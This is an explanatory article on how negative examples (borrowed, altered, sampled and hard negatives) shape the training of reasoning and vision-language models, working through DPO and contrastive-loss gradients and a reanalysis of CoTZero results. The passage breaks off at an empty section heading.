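# Negative examples in the training of reasoning models

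## What negative examples are and how they enter training

In machine learning, a negative example, or negative, is a training item marked as wrong, worse or mismatched, while a positive is one that counts as right. Developers of language models use negatives to teach a model to tell good answers from bad ones and, in mathematics and similar tasks, sound solutions from unsound ones. A negative may be an answer to another question, a correct text with a word altered, a model's own failed attempt, or an error designed to look convincing. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) criticises most training methods for treating all of these alike.

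### One problem and four wrong solutions

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one, a kennel has 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs. Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3. The task is to find how much food the dogs need in a week.

The correct solution takes four steps. The German Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day and the Bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6. Together they eat 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day, which is 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms a week. Here are four negative examples for the same problem.

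| Where the text comes from | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution to another problem | Brad gets 100 / 5 = 20 dollars. Jeff gets 20 × 4 = 80 dollars. | 80 |
| The correct solution with one number changed | 3 × 5 = 15. 2 × 3 = 6. 15 + 6 = 21. 21 × 7 = 141. | 141 |
| A model's attempt at the problem | The German Shepherds eat 5 × 7 = 35 kilograms. The Bulldogs eat 3 × 7 = 21 kilograms. 35 + 21 = 56. | 56 |
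| A fluent argument from a false theorem | A mixed group eats as much as the same number of animals on the average ration. The average of 5 and 3 is 4. Five dogs eat 5 × 4 = 20 kilograms a day, and 20 × 7 = 140. | 140 |

The text about Jeff and Brad is a *cross-instance negative* because it pairs the kennel problem with a solution to a different problem. Every line of the solution is true, so the mismatch is its only fault. The question can also be the mismatched part. In *CoTZero*, Du, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer yes-or-no questions about pictures, and one of their methods pairs an image with a question written for a different one.

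The 141-kilogram solution is a *lexically perturbed negative*, a correct text made wrong by changing a few words, numbers or relations. Du and colleagues also make these. They take a question whose answer is yes, replace a key word to change the answer to no, and then check that the new question is grammatical and that its answer did change.

The 56-kilogram solution is a *sampled negative*, a wrong solution that a model produced while trying to solve the problem. It came from a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on GSM8K. The model multiplied each ration by seven days but left out the number of dogs.

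The 140-kilogram solution is invented, but Di and colleagues produce many like it by training a model to reason coherently and still end on a wrong answer. The solution's arithmetic is correct, and its rule about average rations would hold if the kennel had equal numbers of each breed. A hurried reader might well accept it, which makes it a good candidate for a *hard negative*, a negative example that is difficult for a model or scorer to tell from a positive one. Hard negatives are also called near misses, an idea that Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trace to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning.

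### How a negative was made and how hard it is

"Cross-instance", "lexically perturbed" and "sampled" describe where a negative came from. "Hard" describes how difficult it is for a particular judge to recognize the negative as wrong, and neither property determines the other. If the borrowed solution had come from a problem that asked for one day's food for the same five dogs, it would end at 21 kilograms and match the correct solution until the last step, so a cross-instance negative can be a near miss. A negative with an altered number can be easy to spot, for example if its last line read 21 × 7 = 9.

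Hamdan and Yuret built a graded set of wrong answers for multiple-choice science questions. For a question about which substance is a compound, the right answer is table salt. The wrong answers include "salt water", an option from the same question; "reduce the energy requirements", an answer to a different question in the same test; and "is playing the piano", from an unrelated test. The last two are both cross-instance negatives, but only the one about energy sounds scientific.

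How hard a negative is also depends on what judges it. A calculator immediately catches the error in the 141-kilogram solution but not the one in the 140-kilogram solution. In one example from Di and colleagues, the scoring model gave a correct solution +3.21, an ordinary sampled negative −3.13, and a deliberately plausible negative +3.34, so it ranked the plausible negative above the correct solution. Carefully handcrafting a negative also doesn't guarantee that it will be hard. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) tested models that match images with captions, and compared handcrafted negatives with mined ones, which are wrong candidates that other models had ranked highly. The handcrafted negatives were harder in one comparison, by 8 to 16 points of accuracy, and easier in another, by 4 to 8 points.

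A *false negative* is a correct item labelled as a negative. If a program grades kennel solutions by comparing the last number with 147, a solution that ends in "147,000 grams" becomes a false negative. A mistake in the answer key has the same effect, and the people who checked GSM8K still disagreed about the answers to 1.7% of a sample of its problems after a round of repairs. The share of false negatives can be far larger. For *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 3,660 supposedly wrong mathematics solutions by type of error. It attributed 2,599 of them to the evaluation system, a category that covers wrong answer keys and misread answers. The count is rough because a model did the sorting, but many of those solutions were probably correct. Mining can also produce false negatives. In the caption study, all three human annotators agreed that a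 mined caption was incorrect in only 51 to 64% of cases.

The opposite mistake also happens when a flawed solution reaches the right number and grading by final answer counts it as a positive example.

### Reasoning models and their training

A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it gives a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was instructed to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The steps make a large difference to accuracy. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to give only final answers, its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%.

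Developers take a model pretrained to predict general text and train it further in stages. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the usual order is supervised fine-tuning, optional direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 Think, an open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), went through all three. For its 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million reasoning traces for supervised fine-tuning and about 200,000 preference pairs for preference optimization. Before reinforcement learning began, that version had therefore received roughly one explicit negative example for every eleven or twelve solutions to imitate.

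*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) gives the model a problem and adjusts its parameters to make each successive token (a word or a piece of one) of an example solution more likely. If the example solution is wrong, the model learns to imitate it too. To use a wrong solution as a negative example, the developer can build a training item whose correct output is a verdict. Du and colleagues train their model to answer "no" to the altered questions. For the kennel, the item could be the 141-kilogram solution followed by "Is this correct?", with "no" as the output. Other researchers, whom Tian and colleagues survey, add a marker or prefix to wrong solutions to distinguish them from correct ones, or have a stronger model rewrite them into correct ones. Tian and colleagues themselves also train on unmarked wrong solutions, which the model learns to imitate.

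*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) works on pairs. Each pair holds a problem, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the negative is the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model, which is normally a copy of the model as it stood before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

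$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\ \text{ for } i = w, l
$$

- $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected answer (l for "losing").
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model in training, whose parameters are $\theta$.
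- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio, $\rho_w$ for the chosen answer and $\rho_l$ for the rejected one, is positive if the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if it has become less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. A larger value keeps it closer.
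- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in the data.

For a pair that sets the correct kennel solution against the 56-kilogram one, with $\beta = 0.1$, both logarithms start at 0 because the two models are identical. The loss is then 0.69, since $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5. If training moves the chosen answer's logarithm to 2 and the rejected answer's to −3, the difference is 5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on this difference, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the correct solution would then be less likely than before training. The gradient of the loss, which sets how far each pair moves the model, shrinks as the difference grows.

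A *reward model* scores answers, and developers usually train it on pairs of better and worse answers too. The negative is the answer that should score lower. If $r(x, y)$ is the score, $y_w$ the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one, the standard loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, which follows from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The scores from Di and colleagues show that a harder negative produces a larger loss. The correct solution scores 6.34 points above the ordinary sampled negative, which gives a loss of about 0.002, so the reward model can learn almost nothing from that pair. The correct solution scores 0.13 points below the plausible negative, which gives a loss of 0.76. Cobbe and colleagues used individually labelled solutions instead of pairs. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one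 correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a scorer, which they call a verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one became the answer.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The model samples solutions to a problem, and the check compares their answers with the key. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a plain version in which a correct solution gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. The wrong solutions are sampled negatives, written by the model in its current state, and training makes them less likely. Because this version gives every token in a solution the same reward, if the model wrote the 56-kilogram solution, the correct step 35 + 21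 = 56 would get the same −1 as the steps that left out the number of dogs.

Many systems then compare each solution with the others that the model sampled for the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Du and colleagues use, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct, and rewards are +1 for correct and −1 for wrong, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each correct solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group's negatives supply no reward signal.

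### Rejection sampling

The common recipe for SFT does not use negatives. In *rejection sampling*, a developer has a model write several solutions to each problem, keeps those whose final answer matches the key, and discards the rest. *STaR* (2022) is an early form, in which a model trains repeatedly on its own correct solutions. When it gets a problem wrong, it receives the correct answer and writes a justification for it. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) calls fine-tuning on such filtered solutions a widely adopted approach, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a round of it between two stages of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses the filter as a weight on each sampled solution, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The 56-kilogram solution gets weight 0, so it has no effect on the model.

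Developers had good reason to discard solutions with wrong answers, since SFT trains a model to imitate whatever solutions it is given. *Self-Explore* (2024) points out that when answers are numbers, a correct one strongly suggests that the reasoning behind it is sound. Few faulty arguments reach a number like 147 by luck. The inference is much weaker for yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time, and *STaR* warns that many poor justifications pass the filter there. Discarding a whole solution because its final answer is wrong is also crude. Tian and colleagues object that the discarded solutions often contain valid intermediate steps. The 141-kilogram solution, for example, is correct up to its last number.

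## How a negative example moves the decision boundary

The *decision boundary* of a model that judges answers is the line, in the space of possible inputs, between the answers it accepts and those it rejects. One correct answer and one wrong answer show that the boundary must pass between them, but many lines do, and most would misjudge other answers. How much a negative example narrows the choice of boundary depends on how it differs from the correct answer.

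### Near misses

For his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, Winston (1970) developed a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes its lessons. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as "supports" and "touches". It first stored the network for an arch made of two upright blocks with a third on top. A teacher then showed it the same blocks with the uprights pushed together and told it that this was not an arch. The most important difference was the contact between the uprights, so the program added a rule against it. From a scene in which nothing held up the top block, it learned that the top block must be supported. Finally, a positive example with a wedge on top led it to widen "brick" to "prism" in its description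 of the top block.

A near miss, in Winston's sense, is a negative example that differs only slightly from the concept, ideally in one respect. A single difference shows which respect matters. If the uprights had touched and also supported nothing, the program could not have determined which fault disqualified the scene. A heap of rubble would have left dozens of possible faults. In *Lecture 15* of a later MIT course, Winston adds that near misses always narrow the program's description, while positive examples always broaden it.

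The method required the teacher to pick the examples by hand and to know how the program represented the concept internally, as McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) note in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*. Their system finds near misses automatically by retrieving stored examples that closely resemble a new one but have a different label. In a test on 60 map regions in six categories, including bays, straits and isthmuses, its best accuracy was 77%, compared with 62% without the near-miss step.

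Human teachers tend to choose negatives close to a concept's boundary without being told to. Ouyang and Frank (2017) found this in *Pedagogical learning* when they asked online workers to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "five digits" or "enclosed in square brackets", and analysed the examples from 39 of them. One teacher's negative for the bracket rule was "[re7a8", which lacks only the closing bracket. Many negatives were positives with a small edit, such as 1234 after 12345. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that were within two edits of each other, each teacher's set formed 3.27 groups on average, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

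The study shows how people teach, but it did not compare their negatives with random ones. It also suggests that a near miss is more useful to a learner who knows that somebody chose it. Ouyang and Frank gave the teachers' examples to two simple programs, one that assumed a helpful teacher and one that assumed random examples. In the most favourable setting, the first had an accuracy of 0.8 and the second 0.25. The usual training of a language model doesn't assume a helpful teacher, so the model can learn only from the examples themselves.

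### Two features and a straight line

A toy version of the kennel problem shows what a model can learn from different negatives. Each answer has two numbers. *Topic match* is 3 if the text is about the kennel and 0 otherwise. *Correctness* is 1 if every step is true and 0 otherwise. The correct solution is the point (3, 1). The borrowed solution about Brad and Jeff, a cross-instance negative, is (0, 1). The 141-kilogram solution, a lexically perturbed negative, is (3, 0). Topic match has the wider range because changing the subject alters far more of a text than changing one digit.

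Suppose the learner draws the *maximum-margin line*, the straight line that separates positives from negatives and stays as far as possible from the nearest example on each side. With one positive and one negative, this line crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle.

| Negatives in training | Boundary | Borrowed answer (0, 1) | Altered answer (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
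| Borrowed only | topic = 1.5 | rejected | accepted |
| Altered only | correctness = 0.5 | accepted | rejected |
| Both | topic + 3 × correctness = 4.5 | rejected | rejected |

The learner needs both negatives, because with only the borrowed one it accepts anything about the kennel, including the wrong answer, and with only the altered one it accepts any true text, including one about Brad and Jeff.

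With both negatives, the boundary runs halfway between the positive at (3, 1) and the nearest point on the segment joining the negatives. That point is (2.7, 0.1). It lies nine tenths of the way from the borrowed negative to the altered one, so the altered negative has nine times as much influence on the boundary's direction. Without the borrowed negative, however, the learner would accept irrelevant answers. A further negative at (0, 0), both off-topic and false, would not move the boundary, because it already lies well inside the rejected region.

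The toy example is much simpler than a real model. Its result depends on the chosen ranges of 3 and 1; if both features ran from 0 to 1, the two negatives would have equal influence. A real model has thousands of features, none labeled "correctness", and must learn from the text what an error looks like. One altered number shows it only one kind of error. A language model also assigns a probability to every possible answer instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. The toy learner starts untrained, while a pretrained model may already assign low probability to off-topic answers, in which case the altered negative might be enough.

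### What distance from the boundary guarantees

Learning theorists have studied how much a learner can infer from a well-placed negative. In the minimum-distance model of *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025), a learner submits an example and receives its label and the closest example with the opposite label. One such exchange is enough to identify a straight boundary, because the shortest path from the submitted example to the other side meets the boundary at a right angle and so gives both its position and its direction.

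Real negatives are never that exact. Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, therefore allow the contrasting example to miss the ideal point by a distance of up to $f(r)$. Here $r$ is the distance from the submitted example to the boundary, and $f$ is a function that never decreases as $r$ grows. The learner draws its own boundary at a right angle to the line between the example and its contrast. If the true boundary passes through the centre of the space, they prove that

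$$
\text{error} \le \frac{f(r)}{\pi r}
$$

where the error is the share of all points that the learner misjudges, with points spread evenly over a ball. A miss of $f(r)$ at distance $r$ tilts the learner's boundary by an angle of at most $f(r)/r$ radians, and two boundaries through the centre that differ by an angle $\alpha$ disagree about a share $\alpha/\pi$ of the points.

The bound depends on the ratio of $f(r)$ to $r$, so being close to the boundary helps only if the contrasts improve faster than the distance shrinks. If $f(r) = r^2$, an example at distance 0.4 guarantees an error of at most 13%, and one at distance 0.1 guarantees at most 3%. If $f(r) = r/4$, the bound is 8% at every distance. If the boundary need not pass through the centre, the bound becomes $2^k f(r)/r$ in $k$ dimensions, which is useless in a high-dimensional space unless the contrasts are extremely precise.

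When the contrasts improve fast enough, the learner needs far fewer queries. Finding a cut-off on a line to within an error of $\varepsilon$ normally takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, because each query halves the remaining interval. Ravari and colleagues prove that about $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries are enough if the contrasts' error shrinks like $r^p$ with $p > 1$. If $f(r) = r^2$ and the learner submits each contrast as its next query, its distance from the boundary can fall from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. For an error of one in a million, the two expressions are about 20 and 4 in base-2 logarithms, although the theorem does not specify the constant factors.

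In the toy example, the line from the altered negative alone is 18 degrees from the line that both negatives give, and the line from the borrowed negative alone is 72 degrees from it. This fits the theory, but the theory does not establish that near misses are better training data for language models. Ravari and colleagues assume that contrasts improve near the boundary and that every label is correct. Their learner is also given the rule that produces the contrasts, and in the results on the number of queries, it chooses which examples to submit.

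### How the DPO gradient weights a pair

Winston's program rewrote its description after one near miss. A language model changes in many small steps, and the gradient determines how much each negative contributes to a step. In direct preference optimization, an answer's *log-ratio* is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The *scaled margin* $z$ of a pair is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-ratios, that of the chosen answer $y_w$ minus that of the rejected answer $y_l$. It measures how far training has already separated the two answers. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ with respect to $z$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which equals $\sigma(-z)$. The reference model is fixed, so its terms drop out when one differentiates $z$ with respect to the parameters $\theta$. By the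 chain rule,

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right]
$$

The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. If the model has moved the wrong way and the margin is −4, the weight is 0.98. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

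At the start of training, every pair has a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however absurd its negative. Easy pairs then lose their weight because their margins grow quickly. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simplified model of DPO in which an answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each pair pushes the feature weights in the direction of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's features.

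In the toy example, that difference is (3, 0) for the borrowed negative and (0, 1) for the altered one. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and both feature weights start at 0. Adding the pushes from the two pairs in one step of size 1 raises the feature weights to 1.5 for topic and 0.5 for correctness. The borrowed pair now has a margin of 4.5 and a weight of 0.011. The altered pair has a margin of 0.5 and a weight of 0.38, which is 34 times as large.

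Further training on an easy pair adds little to its margin. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solve the equations for one pair in isolation and find that the scaled margin eventually grows like the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds only about 2.3. When many pairs share the same parameters, the hard ones eventually dominate the gradient. If their gradients conflict with what the model learned from the easy pairs, the easy pairs' margins can shrink again.

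Reward models weight pairs of answers in the same way, with the difference between the two scores in place of $z$. In the example from Di and colleagues, the pair with the ordinary wrong solution has a weight of 0.0018 and the pair with the plausible one has 0.53, about 300 times as much. To remedy this, *APLOT* (2025) subtracts a required margin from the score difference, so the weight falls off only after the better answer leads by more than that margin. A margin of 3 would raise the weight of the pair with the ordinary wrong solution to 0.034.

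A pair with a high weight is not necessarily useful, because the direction of the push also matters. Cai and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. A wrong program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in what it selects. A near miss that returns the larger of zero and the list's maximum fails only when every number is negative. Both the near miss and the correct program select the maximum, so that feature cancels out of the difference, and the model learns from the pair only that the zero is wrong. Winston wanted this from a near miss, but it does little for a model that has not yet learned to select the maximum.

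*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defines a hard pair as one whose two answers have similar quality scores. DPO on 5,000 easy pairs led to a higher score than DPO on 5,000 hard pairs on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions. The training loss also fell faster on the easy pairs.

### Many negatives at once

*InfoNCE*, a loss from contrastive learning, compares a positive with a whole group of negatives. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) applies it to solutions that a model samples for one problem, in a training method named ConSPO. For one correct solution with score $s^+$ and wrong solutions with scores $s_1^-, s_2^-, \dots$, the loss is

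$$
\mathcal{L} = -\tau \log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}
$$

The score is the average log-probability per token under the current model. The *temperature* $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between scores. With one negative example, the loss becomes $-\tau\log\sigma((s^+ - s^-)/\tau)$, which has the same form as the DPO loss.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of negative $j$ is

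$$
P_j = \frac{e^{s_j^-/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k^-/\tau}}
$$

This is how strongly training pushes that score down. For any two negatives, the ratio of the pushes is $e^{(s_j^- - s_k^-)/\tau}$, so training always pushes the higher-scoring one down harder. For example, suppose the correct kennel solution has a score of 4 and $\tau = 1$. The scores in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Real average log-probabilities are never above 0, but only the differences between scores matter.

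| Negative | Score | Push $P_j$ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, 141 kilograms | 3 | 0.259 | 88% |
| Sampled, 56 kilograms | 1 | 0.035 | 12% |
| Borrowed, Brad and Jeff | −3 | 0.0006 | 0.2% |

The altered negative receives about 400 times the push of the borrowed one. If the correct solution's score rose to 8, the total push would drop from 0.295 to 0.008, but each negative's share would stay the same. A lower temperature concentrates the push further. At $\tau = 0.5$, the altered negative would receive 55 times the push of the sampled one, up from 7 times.

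This concentration comes from the loss, not from contrasting right and wrong answers in general. In group relative policy optimization with right-or-wrong rewards, every wrong solution in a group has the same coefficient, however high the model scores it. The concentration also depends on how solutions are scored. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) uses a similar loss but scores each solution by the log-ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the previous version. These log-ratios all start at 0, as in DPO, so a hard negative would start with the same push as any other. *ReNCE* therefore adds a reward-dependent term that gives a slightly larger initial push to wrong solutions that also have the wrong format, which are the worse negatives.

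### Three ways an irrelevant negative can fail

An irrelevant negative can still be useful. Cai and colleagues found that wrong programs moved to other prompts were better negatives than gibberish of the same length. When an irrelevant negative fails, it may be because it gives almost no gradient, teaches a shortcut or has the wrong label, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

If a reward model already scores the text about Brad and Jeff far below the correct kennel solution, the pair produces almost no gradient. The same is true of InfoNCE when the score is the model's own probability. In DPO, the pair still changes the model in the early steps and loses its effect later, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if the reference model would almost never have written the rejected answer. A harder negative would restore the gradient, while more borrowed texts of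 the same kind would mostly add computing time.

A *shortcut* is a feature that separates positives from negatives in the training data but doesn't make an answer right. In the toy example, the borrowed negative taught the learner to check only the topic. Length, vocabulary or formatting could also be shortcuts if they differed consistently between chosen and rejected answers. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows how this happens in training on factual questions. It approximates each pair's margin as the sum of a factual part, which varies between pairs, and a style part, which is the same for every pair. At the start of training, every pair has equal weight, so the style parts all push in the same direction and add up across the data.

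*Style-Debiased DPO* corrects for style using reversed pairs, in which the favoured style is on the rejected side. If these make up a fifth of the data, each gets four times the weight of an ordinary pair. The style contributions then cancel in the first gradient, leaving only the factual ones. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if style has the same effect in every pair. Adding more pairs with the original style difference would strengthen the shortcut.

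A text borrowed from another example to serve as a negative can happen to be correct. The question "Is there a dog?", written for one photograph, may also have the answer "yes" for another. If the training data label this text as a mismatch, it is a false negative, and DPO's weighting, which emphasizes hard pairs, will emphasize the mistake. If the model rightly scores the false negative higher, with a margin of −4, the pair has a weight of 0.98, which is 55 times the weight of a correctly labelled pair with a margin of 4.

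Xu and colleagues calculate what happens when a share $\varepsilon$ of the preference labels are reversed at random. At scaled margin $z$, the correct labels push it up with strength $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-z)$, and the reversed ones push it down with strength $\varepsilon\,\sigma(z)$. The two balance at

$$
z^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}
$$

The margin settles at about 2.9 with 5% of labels reversed and at about 1.4 with 20% reversed. Without errors, it would grow indefinitely. The calculation treats errors as random, but false negatives from borrowing are likely to cluster where two problems resemble each other.

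The training loss only partly distinguishes these failures. It is close to zero both for a pair the model could always separate and for one it separates by a shortcut, so a developer has to test the model on altered answers to see which it is. The loss tends to stay high for both false negatives and genuine hard negatives, so someone has to check the answer to tell them apart.

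## Direct comparisons of borrowed and altered negatives

Two experiments come close to testing directly whether negatives near a correct answer are better training data. In each, the researchers changed where the negatives came from and measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Du and colleagues trained a model on yes-or-no questions about pictures, and negatives borrowed from other pictures made it less accurate than before training. Hamdan and Yuret trained a model on wrong answers to science questions, and even answers borrowed from an unrelated test improved accuracy. Closer negatives did better in both experiments, and the results conflict only on whether distant ones do harm.

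### How CoTZero turns a picture into a false question

CoTZero, the method Du and colleagues propose, starts with only images. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, writes a detailed caption. A language model breaks the caption into triples that each link two things by a relation, such as (room, has, pink chairs). From each triple it writes a true question, then swaps a key word to make a false one. In one example, a picture of a brightly coloured room yields "Is the room cozy?", and the model replaces "cozy" with "messy".

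No person labels the data, so errors and omissions in the caption can make the labels wrong. If the caption mentions pink bunting but leaves out a red pennant, the altered question "Does the bunting have red?" becomes a false negative. The swap can also make a question ungrammatical, despite the grammar check. The illustrated question about the messy room reads "Is the room in a messy?", and a model could learn to reject such a question for its grammar without looking at the picture.

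Questions from a single triple are short, so another language model merges similar ones into longer questions. One of these combines five facts about two rabbits, including a red scarf, a lute and a yellow egg. The chain of thought in the training text then splits the long question back into parts, answers each part and combines the answers. One false part makes the whole question false, so an altered compound question is a near miss in Winston's sense. For one picture, the question was whether a cozy living and dining area had food on the table and a sofa in the bedroom area. The untrained model answered yes, while the trained model checked the parts, rejected the one about the bedroom and answered no.

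### The comparison and its gaps

Du and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. Their test has 100 images, 20 from each of five collections. They made the test's false questions by swapping words, the same method they used to make the altered negatives for training. At the harder levels, they surrounded the false detail with more true ones.

| Negatives in training | Accuracy | F1 |
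|---|---|---|
| None | 65.30% | 71.98 |
| Questions from other images | 51.61% | 67.68 |
| Lexically altered questions | 65.59% | 74.80 |

F1 combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" that the model answers "yes". Du and colleagues attribute the poor result for borrowed questions to their lack of relevance to the image, which may add misleading noise. They say altered questions keep the structure of the original, so the model learns a meaningful boundary from them.

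The comparison probably lacks an important control, a model trained on true questions alone, because the scores in the row without negatives match those of the untrained model elsewhere in the paper. Every true question has the answer yes, so a model trained only on those might learn to say yes to everything even without borrowed negatives.

Du and colleagues use both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but do not state which of them produced these results. They also do not state how many borrowed questions they used or which answer they attached to them, although it was presumably "no".

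Altered negatives raised accuracy by only 0.29 points over the untrained model, which is less than one more correct answer would add. Du and colleagues do not give the underlying counts, but they can be inferred from the percentages. The accuracies of the two trained models fit 96 and 122 correct answers out of 186. The untrained model's accuracy fits no whole number out of 186, but it does fit 128 out of 196. One true and one false question for each of the 100 images would make 200, so the researchers may have dropped answers they could not read as yes or no.

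With 186 questions, the 95% margin of error for an accuracy near 65% is about ±7 points, so the 0.29-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The 14-point gap between the two trained models is much harder to attribute to chance in the choice of questions, although a second training run might have given a different gap.

The larger gains in the paper come from the compound questions. With altered negatives in all three cases, accuracy was 65.31% without merging, 77.42% with merging by fixed templates, and 81.21% with the full method. It is unclear whether the model trained on borrowed negatives also used compound questions.

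### A model that almost always says yes

The model trained on borrowed questions, with an accuracy of 51.61% and an F1 of 67.68, looks much more like a model that always says yes than one that guesses at random. On a test with equal numbers of true and false questions, both would have an accuracy of 50%, but always saying yes gives an F1 of 66.7, while random guessing gives 50. If borrowed questions had only added noise, one would expect the model to drift towards guessing. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports a real example of a model that always says yes. In one setting, MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question of the kind "Is there a chair in the image?", for an accuracy of 50.00% and an F1 of 66.67.

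Accuracy and F1 together determine how often a model was right in each direction. Let $A$ be the accuracy and $t$ the share of all test questions to which the model correctly answers yes. If F1 treats "yes" as the class to find, then

$$
F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + (1 - A)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}
$$

and the remaining correct answers, $A - t$, are correct rejections. For the borrowed questions, $t$ is 0.6768 × 0.4839 / (2 × 0.3232), or about 0.507. The same calculation for each row gives the following shares, which again do not appear in the paper.

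| Negatives in training | Correctly answered yes | Correctly answered no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 21% |
| Questions from other images | 51% | 1% |
| Lexically altered questions | 51% | 15% |

After training on borrowed questions, the model correctly rejected only about two questions in the test. More surprisingly, correct rejections also fell after training on altered questions, from 21% to 15%, and F1 rose only because the model accepted more true questions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that altered negatives taught the model a sharper boundary, although it did keep most of its ability to reject questions.

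A topic shortcut would explain the near-total loss of that ability. A borrowed question usually concerns things that are not in the picture, so a model can reject it by checking whether the question and the picture share a subject, as the toy learner did when it saw only the borrowed negative. Every false question in the test shares its subject with the picture, so a model that checks only the subject accepts them all. Adding irrelevant questions to the test, which currently has none, would help to show whether the shortcut is responsible. If the model rejected them, the shortcut would be the likely cause. If it accepted them too, it would have stopped rejecting questions altogether.

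False negatives (true questions labelled "no") are a less likely cause. Some probably occurred, because the first 1,000 training examples all used images from one art collection. But false negatives train a model to reject true questions, and this model accepted nearly all true questions.

The shortcut isn't the only possible explanation. MultiModal-GPT also said yes 99.97% of the time when asked about absent objects picked at random, even though checking the subject should often have shown that the answer was no. Vision-language models can therefore develop a habit of saying yes for other reasons, and the comparison can't rule those out without a model trained only on true questions.

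### Likra's two heads

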